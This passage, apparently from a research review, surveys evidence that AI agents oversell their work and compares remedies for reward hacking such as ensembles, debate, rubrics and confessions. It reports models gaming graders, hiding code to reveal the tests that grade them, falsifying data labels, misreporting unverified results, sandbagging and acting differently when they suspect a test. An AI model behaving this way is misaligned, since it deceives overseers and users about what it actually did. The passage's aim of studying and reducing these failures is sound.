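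Greenblatt sees about a 70 per cent chance that within a year the behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45 per cent chance that it will be almost completely gone. These forecasts are for tasks as demanding for the models of 2027 as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt is more confident that agents will stop quitting early than that they will stop overselling.

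The prospects are worse for tasks that are very hard to check, where Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist. On these tasks, experts often disagree, tests are of little use and judging an answer may be almost as hard as producing it. Companies also have a much weaker commercial reason to fix faults that hardly anyone can detect than faults their customers notice. AI safety research contains many tasks that are this hard to check, so Greenblatt regards the problem as more serious than an inconvenience for programmers.

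### Epoch AI checks the write-ups

One way to measure overselling is to give an agent a task with a known standard and compare its report with an independent check of its work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind by the research group Epoch AI, which asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. The standard was the improvement achieved by SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

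On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement. But it was slower, and when the researchers compared scores after similar training times, the part that followed the rules achieved only 15 per cent. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, whose results vary by chance, and reported inflated scores. This can make a useless method look effective. If a method has no effect and the scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true score. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training).

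Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups described their methods at length, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods built on. The write-ups misled by omission, as the report on the asynchronous code had, though Owen and Bye note that neither was directly untrue.

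Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial copy of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account, though it had searched the code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it. It then presented a change that had contributed little to its score as its main novelty.

This is firmer evidence than Greenblatt's anecdotes because the researchers could compare the reports with logs, reruns and a published result. It also extends the finding to OpenAI's models. But it comes from a single task, and Owen and Bye do not claim to know whether the misleading reports came from intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

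METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, had trouble measuring Sol's ability because the result depended heavily on how it treated Sol's attempts to cheat. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR cautions that the prompts and software used in an evaluation can also affect the rate of cheating. OpenAI had to approve METR's summary before publication.

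### What the developers report

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which covers the model's safety tests, describes a case in which the model falsely reported completed work. In a simulation of internal use, Sol edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although, by OpenAI's account, it knew it had not. When challenged, it found that the script had been given the expected result instead of computing it.

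OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists overstating confidence and overclaiming success as typical examples of the model's less severe misbehaviour. To compare Astra with Sol, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, had each model write a new final turn, and used an AI monitor to check for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged low-severity problems in 13.62 per cent of Astra's turns and 19.46 per cent of Sol's. Astra had fewer flags than Sol for deception, concealed uncertainty and reward hacking, among other problems.

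That is a 30 per cent reduction, but OpenAI's monitor still flagged about one task in seven. The figure includes faults other than overclaiming, so it is not a rate of false reports. It could also be too low, because the monitor is a language model and Greenblatt found that persuasive write-ups can fool AI reviewers. The monitor should be harder to fool, though, because it could see the agent's actions as well as its report.

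Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a much larger difference between the two models. In a simulated research task described in the same system card, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated false claims or withheld corrections, unlike the agents that readily admitted their omissions to Greenblatt. Apollo does not treat the low rate as substantial evidence of good behaviour, partly because Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it might be in a test, doing so in about half of the samples at the highest effort setting.

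Anthropic reports a large improvement in a narrower behaviour, dishonest summaries of code. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a rate of 4.6 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog. The older figure is some evidence for Greenblatt's view, since Sonnet 4.6 is a smaller model from the same generation as Opus 4.6. The newer one suggests that developers can reduce the fault considerably where they can measure it. However, a code summary is fairly easy to check against the code, and Fable 5 also wrote the research write-up that misled by omission in Epoch AI's experiment.

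Anthropic has described its models more favourably than Greenblatt does. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best aligned release by a significant margin on essentially every measure. Greenblatt replied that the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also given a good impression. Companies improve their scores on the measures they have. A fixed set of tests also becomes easier as models become more capable, while misbehaviour is most common on tasks near the limit of their ability. Greenblatt also noted that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, about as often as earlier models.

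### The models of late 2026

Little independent evidence exists yet on Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra because both are new. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including these two, did real tasks from Epoch AI's work to the standard it expects of its employees. The models therefore still produce unfinished or inadequate work, but this result doesn't show that they oversell it.

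More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. In passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic describes how teams of scientists used Mythos 5.2 for biological research. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty": it tended to overrate minor variations on existing work. Epoch AI had found the same fault in the write-ups of Fable 5 and Sol. Mythos 5.2 may simply have misjudged the work, since nothing in the quoted passages suggests that it knew it was exaggerating.

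Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models clearer communicators than their predecessors. Clearer writing could make omissions in a report easier to spot, or it could just make the report more convincing. Anthropic's behavioural tests are also harder to interpret than before. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

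No comparable measurement of overclaiming seems to be available for Gemini 4.

Some heavy users describe a better experience than Greenblatt's. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026), who runs a personal agent on Anthropic's models, was impressed by how rarely Fable 5's output needed fixing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who used Fable 5.2 before its release, says it still falls well behind people in some areas, but no longer mainly because of simple errors or hallucinations.

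These accounts may well reflect real progress, and different tasks could explain much of the disagreement with Greenblatt. But satisfaction is weak evidence that an agent isn't overselling its work, because Greenblatt's projects also seemed to be going well at first. The gaps appeared only when somebody tried to use the machines or asked whether the code had changed.

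## Remedies that change the judge or the reward

Greenblatt had to tailor each workaround to a particular project, and most of the remedies in earlier sections also address a single fault. Bharadwaj and colleagues' synthetic comparisons mainly reduce a reward model's bias towards jargon and vagueness, Shapira and colleagues' deduction applies to agreement with false beliefs, and hindsight ratings need an outcome that somebody can simulate. Developers who don't know which fault will appear next need a broader remedy. They can rely less on scores that may be wrong, make right answers easier for the judge to recognise, or reward something other than the judge's approval.

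### Averaging several reward models

The KL penalty limits how far training moves a model from its base policy, but it doesn't depend on whether the reward model scores a particular answer correctly. To find unreliable scores, a developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons and combine their scores in an ensemble. If one reward model overrates a bad answer by accident, the others probably won't.

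In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) at Google pretrained five small language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models for each task. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. A developer therefore can't use a standard accuracy test to determine which reward model will stay reliable under optimisation.

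Averaging the scores of several reward models helped select better summaries of Reddit posts, as judged by a larger reward model. The summary that a single reward model picked beat the base policy's summary 85.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent when averaging five models from the same pretraining run and 90 per cent when averaging five from different pretraining runs.

But some exploits survived. An assistant trained against the ensemble wrote about half its answers as lists, though only about 8 per cent of answers in the training comparisons were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the source. In a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong. All the reward models gave these changes higher scores, so averaging the scores made no difference.

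A short calculation shows why. Suppose each reward model's score is the true reward plus two errors, one that all the models share and one of its own. If all three parts have bell-shaped distributions, the real share of each apparent gain is

V(true) / (V(true) + V(shared) + V(own) / k)

where V is the variance and k is the number of models in the average. Let the true reward and the total error both have a variance of 1. If the models share none of the error, one model gives a real share of 50 per cent and five give 83 per cent. If they share half of it, five models give 62.5 per cent, and no number of models can give more than 67. If they share all of it, the figure stays at 50 however many the developer trains.

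All the reward models learn from the same ratings, so they share the raters' biases, such as a slight preference for longer summaries and more copying. They can also share an error that the raters never made, such as a preference for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this happens because optimisation moves the answers far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

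*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses a bound to explain why ensembles help. If a proxy reward is close to the true reward, a model optimised for the proxy will also do well on the true reward. Averaging over training runs can bring the proxy closer to the true reward, but it can't remove an error that every run repeats.

LLM judges share errors too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of AI evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but in both cases the reward kept rising while accuracy on school maths fell.

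*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* compares ensembles with a more active defence. One model, the "hacker", searches for answers that exploit the reward model. A small classifier, the "auditor", learns to recognise those answers from the reward model's internal activations. During the assistant's training, the system multiplies each reward by a power of the auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine.

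With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary PPO training raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1 to 67.6 per cent. An ensemble held it to 49.8 per cent but lowered the helpfulness score from 79.2 to 66.9. The auditor held it to 36.4 per cent and kept helpfulness at 78.6. In a coding test where the model could see the unit tests, ordinary training raised the share of solutions that gamed them from 3.8 to 56.9 per cent. The share was 40.6 per cent with the ensemble and 18.4 per cent with the auditor. But the researchers checked the auditor's examples of good answers against known results, so the method needs some tasks on which the developer can already check which answers are correct.

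### Penalising unfamiliar answers

An ensemble also takes several times as much compute as one reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used only one. They assumed its scores are least reliable for unusual answers, so they deducted points from those answers. Reinforcement learning researchers call this pessimism, which means acting on a low estimate when the true value is uncertain.

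To measure how unusual an answer is, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations, using ordinary answers from the base policy. The network predicts well for answers like those and badly for others, so its error can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity. The corrected score is

reward − λ × (prediction error)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled answers but no human ratings.

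They tested the method with best-of-N sampling from Llama 3.2 3B, using up to 512 answers per question and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each cell shows peak accuracy, then accuracy at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
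| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the loss from over-optimisation. In one problem, Sarah washes 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond washes half as much as Sarah. The correct answer, the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, is 100 pounds. One response had four numbered steps and an equation for each person, but it halved David's total instead of Sarah's and arrived at 50. The reward model scored this response at the 99.8th percentile. With the penalty, it fell to 996th out of 1,000. A short correct response to another problem rose from 976th place to first.

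The penalty did not detect the arithmetic mistake. Yu and colleagues think the laundry answer looked unfamiliar because it lacked the final line the prompt required, which gives the result after four hash signs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from selecting answers in the right format. The 1.7 per cent score on BigBench-Hard also suggests that format matters, because many of the questions are multiple choice and random guessing would score much higher. The reward model had probably selected long answers that never stated a choice in the expected form.

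On the two harder tests, the penalty worked better without the reward model. With the penalty alone, the system chose the most typical answer. This is a sensible fallback when the reward model's scores are misleading, but it cannot find an answer better than those the model usually gives.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty improves on best-of-N in a simplified linear setting. The proof assumes that the reward model scores familiar kinds of answers accurately and errs only on unfamiliar ones. This assumption fails when raters are biased. If the base policy often writes confident wrong answers and raters often approve of them, those answers are familiar, so the penalty doesn't lower their scores, but it does lower the score of an unusual but correct solution.

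### Letting a second model argue back

A better judge would reduce the need for pessimism. In debate, a method researchers proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone can recognise it once an opponent points it out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. In the main condition, each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never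 existed.

Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, sometimes the false one. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within what chance could produce. These participants were in roughly the same position as a rater who reads one persuasive answer that nobody contradicts.

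Debate produced a real but modest gain. The number of people who answered correctly rose from 38 to 53 out of 92, or from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy would still have risen to about 50 per cent if the debate had only made everyone abandon their first choice and guess at random, and with so few people 57.6 per cent is not clearly higher than that. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, when Carro and colleagues pooled the judgements of several people and weighted them by confidence. Group discussion after the debate added no further improvement.

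An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that people judged disputed COVID-19 claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, and that their confidence matched their accuracy better.

Results with AI judges vary. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Their review of earlier work suggests that debate helps when the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot, or when they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate may become less reliable as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study of four oversight games in which debate did best,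 but the overseer's success rate fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Training with a critic

These experiments show how debate affects a judge, but not what a model learns when a debate decides its reward. Kenton and colleagues tested that by adding a critic to their maths experiment. One model played both the solver and the critic, and the weaker judge voted eight times on each answer. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

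With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, about two points higher than without one. That gain closed about 45 per cent of the gap to training on known answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, so a developer with no answer key would lose less accuracy by stopping late.

The solver also learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, but only when it trained without a critic. In that run, about 90 per cent of its answers contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. Over the same run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

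In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every round because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The critic also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it stopped doing so because it received more reward when the solver lost. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge accepted them as real. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

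The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge was shown two solutions side by side, as in ordinary preference data, than when it was shown only one. This happened because the comparison often depended on something other than correctness.

### Training answers to be checkable

A developer can also train the model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. In prover-verifier training, a prover writes solutions and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each one is right. The prover must sometimes help the verifier and sometimes try to convince it of a wrong answer. The verifier trains on both kinds of solution, so it learns to resist tricks, and the helpful prover has to find arguments that a deceptive prover can't imitate.

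A successful result is complete, meaning the verifier accepts the prover's right answers, and sound, meaning no argument can make the verifier accept a wrong one.

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that this training also made solutions easier for people to check under a time limit. But their prover solved about 60 per cent of school maths problems, compared with about 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. They called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

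*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the work between a solver and a translator. The solver trains only for correctness. The translator then rewrites the solution for the verifier and must keep the solver's final answer.

| Model | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
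| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. The 22.3 per cent probably exaggerates the tax, since Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. This matters because the solver was wrong 43 per cent of the time, and the translator had to keep those answers too. If the rewriting only makes arguments smoother, it could make the wrong ones more convincing.

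Both versions need problems with known answers to train the verifier. A clear argument also can't help a checker who doesn't understand the subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that an AI verifier's verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, because it lacked the necessary knowledge.

### Letting a program decide

When the reward comes from a program that compares the answer with a known solution, the model gains nothing by being persuasive. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is the strongest of these remedies where it applies. Kenton and colleagues measured debate against it.

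Checking answers with a program helps only with the part of the task that the program checks. In the earlier medical example, a program that looks for "2 per cent" would accept an answer with the right number even if the explanation were nonsense or the advice dangerous. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about maths, where flawed reasoning can lead to a correct final answer. Tests for code are often even less complete, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. A program also doesn't protect against a bad scoring rule, such as one that rewards guessing.

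Kenton and colleagues also found that the gap between performance on training problems and on new ones was much larger when a program supplied the reward than when an AI judge did. They can't yet explain why, but a correct reward does not ensure that everything the model learns will transfer to new problems.

### Writing a rubric for each question

Much of what people ask assistants to do has no single right answer to look up. A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria for each question. In its simplest form, the reward is a weighted sum:

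reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Each c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is that criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking an answer with a program is the special case with one criterion. Because the criteria are written out, a developer can see why an answer scored well.

A model can still collect points without giving a good answer. A rubric for the medical question might look like this.

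| Criterion | Points | Short right answer | Long wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a chance of about 2 per cent and shows the calculation | 2 | 2 | 0, or 2 with a lenient grader |
| Explains why a rare illness produces many false alarms | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains sensitivity and specificity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 or 4 |

A careful grader gives the right answer 3 points and the long answer 2. But the first criterion has two parts, and a grader that sees a calculation and overlooks the wrong result gives the long answer 4 points, which is enough to win.

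Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this fault in practice. They trained models at Scale AI on medical and scientific questions with one AI grader and checked the results with three stronger ones. With a weak training grader, the training scores rose a lot, but the stronger graders' scores did not rise as much. The most common exploits, which became more frequent as training went on, were partly meeting a criterion with several parts, hinting at something the answer should have stated, and mentioning the right topic without making the right point.

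A stronger grader reduced the problem considerably but could not make up for an incomplete rubric. Judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who compared the answers without it preferred the model from before training. Presumably training had improved the answers on the listed criteria but made them worse in ways the rubric did not cover. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore warn that a higher rubric score does not necessarily mean a better answer.

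Newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar divergence late in training and proposes changing the rubric as training proceeds, so that responses following a fixed template stop getting high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check every criterion they can. For each remaining criterion, the AI grader sees only the evidence it needs, so an impressive introduction can't influence the score for an unrelated criterion. Neither change helps with a quality that the rubric's writer forgot to include.

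### Giving the judge written principles

Writing criteria for every question takes a lot of work, so a developer can instead write a short list of general principles, such as preferring the more honest answer, and have a language model apply them to each case. Anthropic introduced a well-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. The principles are public and easy to revise, and the developer no longer has to rely on raters' passing preferences.

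A principle specifies what the judge should look for but doesn't enable the judge to find it. For example, in Kenton and colleagues' run without a critic, which used a single instruction rather than a set of principles, the judge was rightly instructed to decide whether the final answer was correct, but it could not always solve the problems. Better wording helps when a judge has been rewarding the wrong quality, as some do with agreement, but it can't supply knowledge the judge lacks.

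### Rewarding an honest report of the failure

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get a truthful account of an answer that may be bad, whereas the remedies above aim to improve the answer itself. After the model has answered, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this report for honesty alone. The score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats can keep that reward and receive another for admitting it.

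OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. By OpenAI's definition, this seems to be a share of all answers, not just the bad ones. That would mean the model failed to confess about 9 per cent of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of the tests, and 44 per cent if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

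Another experiment is more informative because it deliberately used a weak judge, which was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to fool the judge by printing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

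In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) use an example to show why a model that cheats on a task may still confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a coding problem and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Suppose also that a false denial would fool the confession judge half the time. The model can support an honest confession by quoting the line of code that cheats, which the judge can easily verify. An honest confession will therefore probably succeed more than half the time and have a higher expected reward than a denial, even though both judges are equally easy to fool.

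This argument depends on how often the judge would believe a denial. On a task that is very hard to check, a claim that everything went well may be as hard to disprove as the answer itself. If the judge accepts such claims 95 per cent of the time, admitting a fault earns more reward than denying it only if the judge credits admissions even more often. A more capable model may also be better at predicting which denials the judge will believe.

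Barak and colleagues report that training made the model more likely to list misbehaviour as a failed instruction, where before it had often only expressed uncertainty. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In most of those cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but not to doing so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. Because confessions follow a fixed form, they may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

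Confessions suit the agents that Greenblatt described, which often admitted an omission as soon as they were asked, because the model is asked to confess every time. They would help less with a model that sincerely overrates its work, and OpenAI found that when a model failed to confess, the cause was usually real confusion. Confessions also do not stop the misbehaviour, because the reward for the original answer stays the same. If a developer began to punish the model for what it confessed, the model would again have a reason to hide it.

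Developers can also use a classifier that checks a model's internal activations for signs of deception and sends suspicious answers to a more careful rater. But Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found that such detectors raise far too many false alarms on answers that differ from those they were trained on.

### The remedies compared

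| Remedy | What it needs | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model ensemble | Several reward models, preferably with separate pretraining | 90% win rate on summaries, against 85.3% for one model (Eisenstein and colleagues) | All the models can share an error |
| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | Prompts and sampled answers | 81.1% on school maths at N = 512, against 71.5% (Yu and colleagues) | Familiar mistakes keep their scores, and unusual right answers lose points |
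| Debate | Capable debaters and a judge who can follow them | People: 41.3% → 57.6% (Carro and colleagues); training: 74.7% peak accuracy, against 72.6% (Kenton and colleagues) | The critic can win with length, quibbles or invented quotations |
| Prover-verifier training | Problems with known answers | A translator kept 56.9% accuracy, against the solver's 57.0% (Kim and Lee) | The ordinary version loses accuracy, and nobody has tested the translator with people |
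| Program-checked answers | A known solution or a set of tests | 77.3% peak accuracy, against 72.6% with an AI judge (Kenton and colleagues) | The program checks only part of the task |
| Rubrics | Criteria for each question and a strong grader | Strong graders reduce exploitation considerably (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Models partly meet criteria, and rubrics omit some qualities |
| Written principles | A judge able to apply them | Accuracy rose to 72.6%, then fell, with one correct instruction (Kenton and colleagues) | The judge may not know which answer is right |
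| Confessions | A second output with its own reward | 4.4% of cases combined misbehaviour with no confession (OpenAI) | The model misses its own honest mistakes, and the misbehaviour continues |
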